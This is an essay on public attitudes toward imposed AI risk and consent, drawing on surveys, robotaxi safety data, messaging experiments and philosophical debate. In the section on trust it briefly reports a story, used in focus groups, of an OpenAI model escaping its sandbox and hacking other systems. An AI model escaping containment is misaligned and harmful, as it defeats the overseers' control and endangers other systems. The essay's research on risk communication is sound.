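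People usually tolerate familiar hazards better than new ones, but growing familiarity with AI has not calmed them much so far. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share using ChatGPT rose from 18% in July 2023 to 44% in February 2026, though the wording of the question changed. AI spread into many more parts of life during those years, and people may have grown used to chatbots while becoming worried about its other uses.

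Choosing to use AI doesn't seem to make people optimistic about it. Gottfried and colleagues found that younger adults used chatbots the most, yet those under 30 were more likely than older people to expect AI to harm society and them personally.

### What people can refuse

Even among everyday uses of AI, people have varying degrees of choice. In the February 2026 survey, 51% of American adults did not use chatbots, and the most common major reason was lack of interest, given by 60% of non-users. These people could apparently avoid chatbots without hardship, but someone whose employer requires one has less choice.

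AI summaries at the top of search results are less voluntary, because they appear whether or not the user asks for them. Six in ten adults said they read them, and another 10% weren't sure if they did, though people who haven't noticed the summaries can hardly consent to them.

A job applicant has even less choice. If a company tells her it uses screening software, she can decide not to apply, but she may then have to pass up most of the jobs in her field. Loan applicants face the same problem with banks. Both may at least be able to find a person to complain to.

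None of these ways of refusing AI would protect people from extinction, which the 51% who never use a chatbot would face along with everyone else.

This makes it hard to interpret a single rating of how voluntary AI is. When Gottfried and colleagues asked people what kind of AI first came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. Many of those who rate "AI" as voluntary may therefore be thinking of chatbots, which they can close. A better questionnaire would include a separate question for each use.

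### How safe must a self-driving car be?

Self-driving cars are the best case for comparing chosen and imposed exposure to AI, because the same car can endanger both passengers who chose to ride in it and pedestrians who had no choice about its being there. Their accidents are also much better documented than those involving most uses of AI.

Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 5% of Americans ever ride in driverless cars, and that 71% would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable doing so. In August 2025, 53% of the 1,002 American adults YouGov polled said they would not be comfortable in a driverless taxi under any circumstances. If price and convenience were the same, 78% would choose a taxi with a human driver and 9% a driverless one.

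People who don't want to ride in driverless cars will still have to share the road with them. In a Gallup poll from the autumn of 2025, 31% expected driverless cars to be in common use within five years, but only 19% thought they were likely to own one within 20 years, according to Gizmodo's *Most Americans Believe Driverless Cars Are Coming*. Many Americans evidently expect these cars to become common but don't plan to buy one.

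In a 2019 study, Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people in China whether various levels of traffic risk were acceptable. Some judged the risks for self-driving cars and others for ordinary cars. By comparing the risk levels that equal shares of each group accepted, the researchers estimated that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as human drivers to be tolerable. Half of the respondents would find the risk broadly acceptable only if it were about 100 times lower than the current risk on the roads.

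A factor of four or five is much smaller than Starr's 1,000, and choice may not be the reason for it. In studies of 4,566 people, published in 2021, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan traced extreme safety demands for self-driving cars partly to a general dislike of relying on algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. If you think you are twice as safe as the average driver, a self-driving car that is only slightly safer than average seems more dangerous than driving yourself.

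That explanation works for drivers who would hand control to the car, but not for pedestrians, who give up no control when a computer replaces a stranger as the driver. Surveys would help to distinguish control from choice if they asked separately how safe the car must be for its passengers and for everyone else, but they more often ask about riding in the cars or about traffic risk in general.

In 2016, the same three researchers asked Americans about a self-driving car that must kill either its passenger or a group of pedestrians. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than ten pedestrians. Yet people preferred to buy a car that would protect them as passengers. Their answers therefore depend on whether they imagine themselves in the car, though a forced choice between deaths reveals little about how much everyday risk they would accept.

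Pedestrians already bear a risk they did not choose from human drivers, who may be drunk or looking at their phones. If lack of choice were the only problem with robotaxis, replacing those drivers with safer machines ought to be welcome. One possible reply is that pedestrians have had a say in traffic law for a century but very little in the arrival of robotaxis. In August 2023, for example, a California state commission let two companies charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at all hours, over the objections of city officials.

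Trust may matter more than either. Rafe and colleagues found that the groups most worried about AI were also the most worried about road dangers such as speeding. But whether people thought AI would drive better than humans depended on how much they trusted AI, and didn't simply follow their level of concern. The German public also rated the risk of self-driving cars 47 points higher than experts did, about three times the average gap between the two groups.

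### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's November 2026 article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*. By this measure, the cars are about 5.6 times as safe as human drivers, just above the level that Liu and colleagues called tolerable. To be 100 times as safe, they would need to have 99% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

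The comparison is only rough, because the analysis is Waymo's own and the respondents were in a different country. The analysis also can't show with any precision whether the cars have fewer fatal accidents, because these are too rare. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have only about three fatal accidents over the distance Waymo's cars covered.

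On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reports that several had driven into a construction closure, and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

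The ban makes more sense if the incident was a warning, like some of the small accidents in Slovic's studies, although it looks excessive judged by injuries alone. When a human drives around a police car, we learn little about other drivers, but Waymo's cars share their software, and several had made the same mistake at once. On a freeway, such a mistake could also kill people in other cars, who had not chosen to ride with Waymo.

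A few officials decided on the ban, and they may simply have thought that cars should stop for the police, so the ban doesn't measure what the public will accept.

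## What do these findings predict about a consent message on AI?

Most research on imposed risk compares how people rate different hazards, such as skiing and nuclear power. A campaigner, however, is choosing how to describe a single hazard. Predicting the effect of a consent message therefore means inferring how people react to different descriptions of one hazard from how they rate different hazards.

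Suppose two people read that advanced AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years. One also reads, "The companies are taking this risk with your life, and nobody asked you." The research supports four predictions about what that extra sentence would change, though the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Demands for rules should change more than estimates of the danger

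The extra sentence about consent gives a reader a reason to object, but little reason to think the risk is higher than 10%, because it contains no evidence about how AI might kill anyone. Consent wording should therefore increase support for rules and leave people's estimates of the danger roughly unchanged.

Hazard ratings support the part about estimates fairly well. Involuntariness barely correlated with perceived risk in 1978 or 2013. Nordgren and colleagues found that choosing a risk made it seem larger, so hearing that you had no choice might make a danger seem slightly smaller.

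The prediction about rules has less support. Starr's accident records can't support a reliable ratio, and in the surveys about preventing deaths, people gave little or no extra weight to lack of choice alone. The remaining support is mostly the argument that people can object to a wrong without fearing it, like the patient whose surgeon performed a harmless procedure without permission. The psychometric surveys are at least compatible with this argument. Fox-Glassman and Weber told participants that an unacceptably high risk called for "serious action, such as legislation to restrict its practice", and participants judged acceptability separately from the size of the risk.

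In Sandman's invented newspaper stories, the same chemical spill seemed riskier to readers when officials were evasive and residents were angry. This is evidence against the prediction, and it comes closer to a test of wording than any hazard rating does. A reader who learns that AI companies never asked the public may likewise suspect them of hiding something. But people often use "risk" to mean how bad a situation is overall, so Sandman's readers may not have thought that anyone was more likely to fall ill. To test the prediction, a researcher would have to ask people how likely they think the harm is.

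### What warnings about extinction have changed

The largest experiments on AI warnings show what effect a message can have without complaining about a lack of consent. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them American and the rest British. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in tone.

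The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. This is equivalent to about one person in four moving up by one point. The rise on a ten-point scale was 0.31, which could easily be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of hypotheses they tested.

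The experiments mainly tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes, and there was no consistent sign that it does. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the larger third experiment did not replicate this result. Participants thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe. They also rated the two as about equally significant if they happened, which is as odd as the German ratings of extinction.

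These results show that a warning can change what people believe AI could do. They are less clear about probability, because the capability question was how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" something, which combines what AI will do with what it could do. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for a petition and for AI policies, but their article's main text gives no results for either, so it doesn't show whether people who came to see AI as more dangerous also wanted more rules.

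A smaller experiment did compare the two. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes a master's project at Oxford in which 1,200 Americans read a fearful, hopeful or mixed article about catastrophic AI risk, or no article. The fearful article raised perceived risk the most, with 9% of its readers giving the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator, the hopeful one slightly more than the fearful one, though the differences among the three could be due to chance. The fearful article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

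The article that alarmed people most did not clearly win the most support for a regulator. This may be partly because readers found the hopeful article more credible and came away thinking that regulation would work. There was only one article of each kind, so something other than tone could explain the result, and Johanna warns that the analysis was "highly imperfect".

Focus groups from summer 2026 also suggest that people can want rules without believing in a catastrophe. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), participants supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. They had also heard about lost jobs, harm to children and privacy, which are reasons enough to want regulation. A consent message might therefore gain support for rules from people who never come to believe AI could cause extinction,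 but almost any other complaint about AI companies might do the same.

If consent wording works, it probably works by making people angry. The forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a March 2026 trial in which Social Change Lab, a British research group, had 3,467 adults read about various harms from AI. Anger was the only emotion that predicted willingness to act. On an index of how well each harm mobilized people, environmental damage scored 100 and human extinction scored 14. An accusation might provoke anger that a warning about extinction alone does not. But people who anger easily may also be more likely to sign petitions, so making other people angry may achieve less than the correlation suggests.

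### The stated number should matter less

Suppose that, without the extra sentence, 45% of readers support a ban when the stated chance is 1%, and 55% support it when the chance is 10%. With the sentence, support might be 55% and 60%. The sentence would have raised support at both stated chances and halved the gap between them, from 10 points to 5.

The main reason to expect this is Baron and Spranca's finding that people with protected values tend to ignore the amount of harm. The extra sentence might lead readers to see the companies' gamble as a violation of such a value.

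That finding is only weak evidence of what a message would do. Baron and Spranca compared people who already held such values with people who didn't, and reading one sentence may not make someone treat a trade-off as a matter of principle. Even if it did, the prediction would not apply to risks so small that people would make exceptions for them.

There is also a decent argument for the opposite result. A patient about to sign a consent form wants to know the odds. If the extra sentence makes readers imagine being asked for consent, they may think about what they would have agreed to, and a 1% risk may seem quite different from a 10% risk. The hazard research doesn't rule this out.

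Probability neglect could hide the effect altogether. If the word "extinction" already makes people treat 1% and 10% alike, the extra sentence about consent can't make their responses to the two numbers any more alike. This is the least secure of the four predictions, but it matters most to a campaigner deciding whether to argue about numbers at all.

### People who already feel imposed on should hardly react

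Many people already feel that nobody asked them about AI, and don't need a campaigner to tell them. Two in three British and American people who distrust AI feel it is being forced on them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) draws on a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries and reports that respondents saw AI as something that happens to them. In the same survey, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

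Mentioning extinction should have a similar effect, because readers can infer that they couldn't escape it. Gregory and Mendelsohn's regressions modestly support this, because choice added almost nothing once they included characteristics such as catastrophic potential and the threat to future generations. Extinction is the worst case on both.

The prediction also depends on which complaint the message contains. Complaining about who made the decision ("A few companies decided this without you") should strengthen a warning about extinction more than complaining that there is no way out ("You cannot escape this"). The first complaint gives readers someone to blame, while the second adds nothing to the warning.

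Consent wording should have the most effect on smaller dangers that people haven't noticed. For example, a job applicant may not know that software rejected her before any person read her application. A message saying that nobody asked her permission to use the software would tell her it was used and also give her a reason to object.

A consent message could seem ineffective because few people are left to persuade. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely American voters in which 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Even a message that persuaded everyone else could add only 18 points. Agree-or-disagree questions tend to inflate agreement, but support for federal oversight was also between 59% and 78% in eight other questions.

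### Trust, benefits and the offer of a remedy

The extra sentence accuses AI companies, so its effect should depend on what people already think of them. People who trust the companies may dismiss the accusation, and people who despise them probably believe it already, so it may have the largest effect on people who haven't made up their minds. This is partly a guess, because the evidence linking distrust to rejection of a technology is nearly all correlational.

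Trust also matters for probability messages. In its first round of focus groups, Engagious cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In the second round, it replaced the warnings with the story of how an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked others. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They no longer saw the catastrophic risks as implausible. The script also changed in other ways, but the result suggests that an accusation alone won't persuade people who doubt that the danger is real.

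People must also trust whoever would enforce the rules. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical study of European attitudes, links support for legal requirements mainly to whether people think current rules are adequate. It also lists trust and the credibility of institutions among the things that support depends on. In the American focus groups, one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?", and some liberals feared that companies would flout the rules or that the government would enforce them badly.

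A consent message should be less effective with people who see benefits in AI if people mainly resent bearing a risk for someone else's profit. A programmer who earns more because of AI has less to resent than an illustrator who has lost work to it. But according to ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*, 43% of people who expected AI to have a very positive impact on the country still thought the government had done too little to regulate it. And in the 2013 risk survey, people did not accept more risk from activities they considered more beneficial.

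Research on fear supports offering a remedy. The forum essay *Fear and collective efficacy under abstract risk* summarizes a model by the communication researcher Kim Witte, in which frightening messages lead to useful action only if people also believe that the proposed response will work. Otherwise, people manage their fear by avoiding the subject or denying the danger. A consent message about extinction could easily have this result, since its readers learn that they may die, that they can't get away, and that nobody wants their opinion. Ending the message with a bill to support at least gives them something to do. Johanna's results fit the model, because support for a regulator seemed to depend even more on believing that regulation would work than on fear.

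Support for a ban also depends on the alternative people are offered. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 57% wanted to ban local data centres when the alternative was to allow them with no rules specific to AI. Only 38% chose the ban when the alternative included guardrails such as safety requirements and help for displaced workers. Describing guardrails may therefore help a campaigner who wants them but hurt one who wants a ban. The poll did not test a consent message, but a message that makes people angry could plausibly increase support for whichever remedy comes with it.

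Some communication specialists would drop the accusation. In its summary of *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the FrameWorks Institute recommends moving away from narratives about corporate interests and inevitable harms. It wants to build public understanding of how people can design AI to reduce bias and serve the public good. That aim differs from stopping superintelligence, so a message that suits one may be useless for the other.

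### Where the five explanations disagree

The four predictions rest on different views of why people object to imposed risks. The table shows what each of the five explanations implies for someone who has just read a warning about extinction.

| If people mainly react to... | Adding the consent sentence | Lowering the stated chance from 10% to 1% | Remedy that should satisfy them most |
|---|---|---|---|
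| The possible catastrophe | Changes little | Reduces demands for rules, unless people neglect probability | Limits on the most dangerous systems |
| Lack of personal control | Changes little, because nobody could escape anyway | Reduces demands | A way to protect themselves, which nobody can offer |
| Unfair sharing of risks and benefits | Increases demands, mostly among people who gain little from AI | Reduces demands | A share of the gains, though offers of money can backfire |
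| Distrust and blame | Increases demands, mostly among the undecided | Changes little if they doubt the source | Independent inspectors |
| A sense of moral wrong | Increases demands but not estimates of the danger | Changes little | A public decision on whether to go ahead |

Distrust and moral objection are the hardest to tell apart, since both imply that the sentence will work and the number won't matter much. People's reactions to possible remedies should help separate them. A person who distrusts the companies should feel better if independent inspectors can shut down a dangerous project. Someone who thinks the companies had no right to take the risk would still object, even with excellent inspectors, because nobody asked the public.

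Most people probably have several of these reasons. If so, no row will fit the results exactly, but researchers could still see which columns change most.

### Why the factor of 1,000 can't set a limit for extinction

Dividing a voluntary risk by Starr's figure of 1,000 could give a limit for the acceptable chance of extinction, but that limit would depend almost entirely on which voluntary risk is chosen. If a mountaineer accepts a 1% chance of dying on a climb, the limit would be one in 100,000. If a skier accepts a one-in-a-million chance of dying in a day on the slopes, it would be one in a billion. These limits differ by a factor of 10,000, and Starr's data give no reason to prefer either.

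Starr's units don't fit AI risk either. Starr compared deaths per hour of exposure among activities with equal benefits. The chance that AI ends humanity within a decade isn't an hourly death rate, and nobody knows what benefit to set against it. Otway and Cohen's refitted lines also give no stable ratio, and they are least informative for benefits as large as those enthusiasts expect from AI.

Death rates also don't reflect that extinction would leave no survivors and no later generations. A one-in-100,000 chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 80,000 expected deaths. Under Starr's measure, that would equal 80,000 separate fatal accidents.

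Survey answers are no better as a basis for the calculation. In 2013, respondents accepted more risk from nuclear power than from skiing, so scaling from their answers would produce a higher limit for the imposed risk.

Economists have approached the problem from different premises. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) asks what maximum probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner would accept in exchange for the faster growth that AI might bring. The answer depends on how much the growth is worth and how bad extinction would be, which are the right questions to debate even though people will disagree about both.

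### Testing the wording directly

We found no direct test of consent wording in messages about AI. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, who repeatedly saw four of them and picked the most and least compelling. The messages covered six themes, none of which was consent, and those about existential risk did worst.

A fairly simple experiment would fill the gap. Everyone would read the same paragraph about AI and extinction, except that half would see the chance of extinction within ten years given as 1% and half as 10%. Half of each group would also read that the companies are taking this risk without the public's agreement. The rest would read a neutral sentence of the same length that names the same companies, so neither the length of the text nor a reminder of who builds AI could explain any difference in responses.

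Participants would then estimate the chance themselves, with answer options far below 1%. They would also say whether they support a particular rule, how angry and how afraid they feel, and what chance of extinction would be low enough for development to continue. The last question is the closest to Starr's because it asks directly about acceptable risk. At the end, participants would be offered a real petition to sign, because people who say they support something often don't act on it.

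The choice of rule affects what the study can detect. If 78% of people already support the rule, a message has little room to raise support, and the gap between the 1% and 10% groups may shrink only because support in both is near the maximum. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 21% preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to mandatory standards, which leaves plenty of room for support to rise. A pilot study could find a rule that about half of people support.

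To have an 80% chance of detecting a real shift from 50% to 55%, at the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 1,560 people per group. Testing whether the stated number matters less takes many more people, because the test compares two gaps, each a difference between two groups, and all four groups add random error. Detecting a five-point difference between the gaps takes about 3,100 people per group, or 12,400 altogether.

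With that many people, the experiment could also detect an overall effect of consent wording as small as 2.5 points. That precision may be necessary. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), messages about public policies moved people's views by 9.74 points on average, but the policies were chosen because few people were discussing them, and each message made a whole argument. One sentence about a familiar controversy will probably have a smaller effect. If the true effect were two points, a simple comparison would need about 9,800 people per group.

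Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 (roughly $8 each) to recruit about 1,600 participants for *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. At that rate, recruiting 12,400 people would cost about $100,000, which is modest by the standards of a national campaign.

Researchers should ask participants how much they trust AI companies, whether they feel AI is being imposed on them, and how dangerous they think it is about a week before they see the message. Asking just before the message would make everyone think about imposition, including the comparison group. The prior estimates of danger matter because the same number can alarm one person and reassure another. Before the Harvard talk, the median estimate in Kestin and Soares' audience was 50%, so most of them would probably have found even 10% reassuring.

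Two additions to the experiment would make the results easier to interpret. First, some participants would read that the companies have been reckless, without any mention of the public's agreement. If that message worked as well as the consent message, blame would be enough to explain the effect. Second, the researchers would repeat the experiment with a smaller danger, such as an AI system that cuts off a city's electricity for a week. Consent wording might fail with extinction because people already know they can't escape it, but still work with a power cut.

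## Is aversion to imposed risk an error or a reason, and can a whole public consent?

If researchers ran that experiment and people who read that nobody had asked them became more supportive of a ban, campaigners would know that the sentence persuades people. They would not know whether readers were right to be persuaded, since the sentence might work by exploiting a bias or by pointing out something that matters.

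Legal scholars, philosophers and psychologists argued about whether aversion to imposed risk is an error or a reason long before the question concerned AI, mostly in relation to nuclear power and chemicals. They disagreed over how governments should spend money on safety. If the aversion is an error, officials should ignore it and save as many lives as they can, but if it is a reason, they may be right to spend more on preventing a death from factory fumes than one from skiing.

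### What a death count leaves out

In *Risk and Rationality* (1991), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argued that aversion to imposed risk is a reason rather than an error. Some of her best evidence came from surveys by Slovic's group, in which students and League of Women Voters members gave nuclear power the lowest fatality estimate of 30 activities and the highest perceived risk. They weren't exaggerating the usual death toll, so by "risk" they must have meant more than deaths in an average year. However, they may have been thinking of the chance of a disaster rather than the lack of consent.

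Shrader-Frechette also imagines an invitation to play Russian roulette with a 1 in 17,000 chance of dying, the same as an official estimate of a reactor's chance of a core meltdown in a year. Someone could understand the odds and still decline because she sees nothing in the game worth dying for, and she could consistently accept the same odds to rescue her child. If the decision depends on what she values, an expert who knows only the odds can't make it for her.

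Experts don't always agree on the odds either. In the 1980s, industry scientists put the yearly risk of death from lifetime exposure to methylene chloride, a solvent, at 3.7 in 100 million. Other scientists put it at 4.1 in a million, about 110 times higher. Only the higher figure reached the level at which the US government usually regulates. This disagreement doesn't make the public's guesses any better, and the experts may still be more reliable than students who think accidents kill 25 times as many people as strokes.

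In a later round of the dispute, Sunstein's 2005 book *Laws of Fear* proposed leaving many decisions about risk to politically insulated experts, who would weigh costs against benefits. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) objected in *Fear of Democracy* that people's beliefs about danger partly reflect their views of a good society. For example, someone who distrusts big business may be quicker to believe that a factory is poisoning the river.

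Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that cultural influence is one of the ways people with limited time and information make mistakes. He seems right about factual beliefs, since whether a factory causes cancer doesn't depend on anyone's politics or what their friends think. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that a real commitment to democracy "forbids simply dismissing such perceptions" as mistakes of this kind. Their answer is strongest when someone accepts the official estimate and still objects, as in "The chance is one in a million, and you had no right to take it," because the objection contains no factual error for an expert to correct.

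Kahan and colleagues criticize Sunstein's plan but concede that its best defence may be that expert analysis keeps the law out of a bitter contest over whose vision of society should win.

### Can officials do without the word "involuntary"?

Another of Sunstein's arguments does apply to the person who says "you had no right". He would ask what she means. If "involuntary" usually means that people didn't know about a risk or couldn't easily avoid it, officials can look at those facts directly. They can warn people who don't know about a risk, and they have a good reason to reduce it themselves when it is hard to avoid. If people know about a risk and could easily avoid it, officials can mostly leave them alone.

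This would make policy less arbitrary, because people disagree about which risks are voluntary. The legal scholar Frank Cross, in *The Subtle Vices Behind Environmental Values* (1997), cites a study of pollution from a smelter. Among risk-averse people, 92% called the danger involuntary, while 64% of the more risk-tolerant called it voluntary. Their answers may have depended more on how they felt about the pollution than on whether they could have moved.

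But Sunstein's translation leaves out whether people agreed to the risk. Imagine two towns with the same smelter, the same warnings and the same house prices. One town voted to accept the smelter, and the other was given no vote. Leaving costs the same in both, so Sunstein's test treats them alike, yet residents of the second town can also complain that nobody asked them. That complaint may not deserve much weight in a health budget, but it is central to the dispute over AI.

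Sunstein's test offers little comfort to AI companies anyway, since nobody can avoid extinction at any price.

### Who bears the cost of public fear

Cross thinks that dread and voluntariness are poor guides to health policy. People dread the unfamiliar, and he points out that the same tendency makes them fear immigrants and strangers. He asks why the government should defer to a fear of new technology when nobody thinks it should defer to those fears.

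He also argues that policies based on public fear often hurt the poor. When regulators phased out DDT, farmers switched to pesticides that break down faster but are more immediately poisonous. This may have protected wildlife and the general public, but it put farmworkers in greater danger. According to Cross, the ban on ethylene dibromide, the fumigant that frightened Americans in 1984, also increased the risk to farmworkers. He cites the lead rules as a success and says that science drove them, not public fear. Lead levels in Americans' blood fell by 78%, and the urban poor, who had suffered most of the harm, benefited most.

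The pesticide cases are evidence against treating public fear as a reliable guide to fairness, but they are weaker evidence against requiring consent. Nobody asked the farmworkers for their consent either, and a rule requiring it might have protected them. Lead was also an imposed risk, since children did not choose to breathe exhaust fumes, so the science and the principle of consent both counted against it.

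Death rates can hide unfairness too. Shrader-Frechette notes that a citywide average for air pollution can look acceptable even though Black residents live in more polluted neighbourhoods than white residents.

Cross's most troubling evidence for the other side is a survey he cites in which people were particularly worried about pesticides, but 71% preferred whichever regulation would save the most lives, regardless of the source of the risk. So people may resent an imposed danger and still not want the government to spend more on it.

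### Margolis and the missing half of the choice

In *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition* (1997), Howard Margolis doubted an assumption shared by many on both sides, that the public disagrees with experts because it cares about qualities such as voluntariness. He thought people often mention those qualities to justify a fear that has another cause.

Margolis examined a standard list of 19 factors that raise public concern. It includes voluntariness, dread and trust, but not the number of people likely to be hurt, although danger is the first thing people mention when asked why they are worried. The list can also explain worry in opposite situations, since it counts both knowing who the victims are and being uncertain who they are as reasons for concern.

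In his own account, people often see either a danger or what they would lose by avoiding it, but not both.

| | Cost of precautions in view | Cost of precautions out of view |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger in view** | People weigh one against the other | "Better safe than sorry" |
| **Danger out of view** | "Waste not, want not" | Indifference |

The public and experts disagree when they focus on different losses. Most people can picture one person dying of cancer, but few can picture what the Department of Energy could have done with a wasted million dollars. Experts can often picture both, but they see mainly the waste once they think precautions have gone too far.

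Margolis tested this with cases in which people suddenly saw what they would have to give up. When the US Food and Drug Administration proposed banning the sweetener saccharin as a possible carcinogen, the public pressed Congress to block the ban. People who used saccharin knew exactly what they would lose.

That test doesn't distinguish his theory from its rival, because people also chose to use saccharin and could stop whenever they liked. Someone who cares about consent would have predicted the same protest, because they would see the ban as the imposition.

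A story that Cross takes from the journalist Michael Fumento is a better test. Residents of Boulder, Colorado, wanted the city to bury overhead power lines because of a possible cancer risk. The city told them they could form a special district and pay for it themselves, and they apparently decided against it. The risk was as involuntary as before, and the only change was who would pay to remove it. This supports Margolis, but it is one anecdote, and the residents may have refused because they saw the risk as a wrong that whoever put up the lines should pay to fix.

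### Nobody signs a form for a power station

Even if lack of consent is a good reason to object, campaigners have to say what would count as consent. Cross points out that every driver endangers pedestrians, some of whom would refuse permission if asked.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver can get an answer from each passenger, but the head of an AI company can't get one from each of eight billion people. If everyone had a veto, somebody would always use it.

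Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who argued that giving everyone a veto would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people. Hansson also argued that anything less shouldn't be called informed consent, because individuals can't opt out. Häggström therefore gives up the medical model and asks for "democratically legitimate collective consent". Several existing practices arguably provide it.

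**Elections** are the most obvious way for a whole public to consent. MacLean (1986), in *Consent and the Justification of Risk Analysis*, accepts that the consent of the governed makes a democratic government legitimate, but thinks it is very hard to say what counts as consent when opinion is divided. Häggström wants election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who understand it, and in August 2025 he saw neither. Few countries ever held an election like that about cars or coal, though a chance of killing everyone arguably deserves more attention than the risk of car accidents. National elections also leave out most of the people at risk. Americans are about 4% of humanity, so even a landslide in the United States couldn't give the consent of everyone else.

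People agree to most power stations only indirectly, through regulation. An official approves the plant under a law that voters could, in principle, have changed. In *Consenting to Geoengineering* (2016), Pak-Hang Wong distinguishes explicit, implied and hypothetical consent, and warns against assuming that only explicit consent is enough. Regulation relies mainly on implied consent. On that basis, Europeans have had some say over AI, because their elected parliament approved the AI Act in 2024. The act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks.

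Silence is a poor sign of agreement unless people knew what was at stake and had a realistic way to object. Without those conditions, the lack of a ban would be weak support for a company's claim that a country has accepted superintelligence. Using a chatbot is also a poor sign of agreement, since someone can want help with a letter without wanting superintelligence.

Hypothetical consent, meaning what informed people would agree to if asked, is even easier to abuse, because developers can supply the answer themselves. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, claims that the moral views of AI company employees are far from representative. If so, these employees are badly placed to guess what everyone else would accept.

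Shrader-Frechette holds that imposing a hazard is justifiable only if the people affected, or their representatives, have given free and informed consent and receive **compensation**. She objects to an American law that capped a nuclear operator's liability at $640 million, when property damage alone could reach $17 billion. She argues that if a disaster is as unlikely as the industry says, the industry should be able to promise full coverage safely. The same argument applies to AI companies, especially since Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. However, compensation cannot address a disaster that leaves no survivors.

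Financial need also makes consent less convincing. Shrader-Frechette describes a dilemma in which the people best able to give informed consent are the least likely to accept a dangerous job. In Appalachia, where the mining companies controlled most of the land and the jobs, a miner who refused the risk had to go without work or leave home.

**A right to refuse** is the most demanding practice. In the 1980s, the US government wanted to store nuclear waste near Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Shrader-Frechette reports that local opinion, on balance, shifted from negative to positive after a citizens' task force negotiated over the plan. The state government still opposed the plan, and Congress cancelled it in 1987. A right to refuse therefore also requires a decision about whose refusal counts.

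Cambridge, Massachusetts, offers a closer model for AI. In the 1970s, the city set up a review board of residents to judge the safety of recombinant DNA research at its universities. The residents questioned the scientists, then let the work go ahead with extra safeguards. Shrader-Frechette would leave the final decision on such questions to representatives, after experts have argued both sides in public. But a country can't protect itself from superintelligence built abroad, just as Cambridge couldn't protect itself from an organism that escaped somewhere else.

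However the public gives its consent, people need to know how much risk they are agreeing to. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for what advanced AI might bring. If every new model carried a separate 2% risk, the chance of extinction would pass 50% by the 35th release, so consent to one model can't count as consent to the whole series.

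As with AI, people living near a power station never individually consented to its risks, but they usually have inspectors, courts and officials they can vote out, and survivors of an accident can change the rules. The consent claim makes most sense as a complaint that comparable procedures for AI are weak or missing, and that nobody could repair them after human extinction.

If legislatures around the world held a well-informed debate and voted to let the AI companies proceed, campaigners who object to the lack of consent would have to accept that most of their complaint had been answered. Anyone who still objected would be arguing that the risk is too high, which is a different complaint.

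### People who never agreed to a halt

Cross's most serious objection is that refusing a risk can endanger other people. Shrader-Frechette makes an exception for compulsory vaccination, because people who refuse a vaccine can put others at risk. Cross replies that this exception leaves little of the rule, since so many refusals put someone at risk. He asks whether a person whose refusal would endanger others needs their consent before refusing.

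A woman whose cancer AI might have cured in five years never agreed to a moratorium. In *Earned Consent*, Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) make a related point about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. They argue that, with the climate crisis getting worse, the consent of states and citizens can be overridden.

Campaigners could answer that a halt only withholds a benefit, whereas the companies are threatening people's lives. That difference is real, but a legal ban also stops people who want to help the patient, which is more like holding back a rescuer than declining to attempt a rescue. Campaigners could also say that a government can lift a ban, while nobody can reverse extinction. Society can indeed reverse a ban, but the patient may die before that happens.

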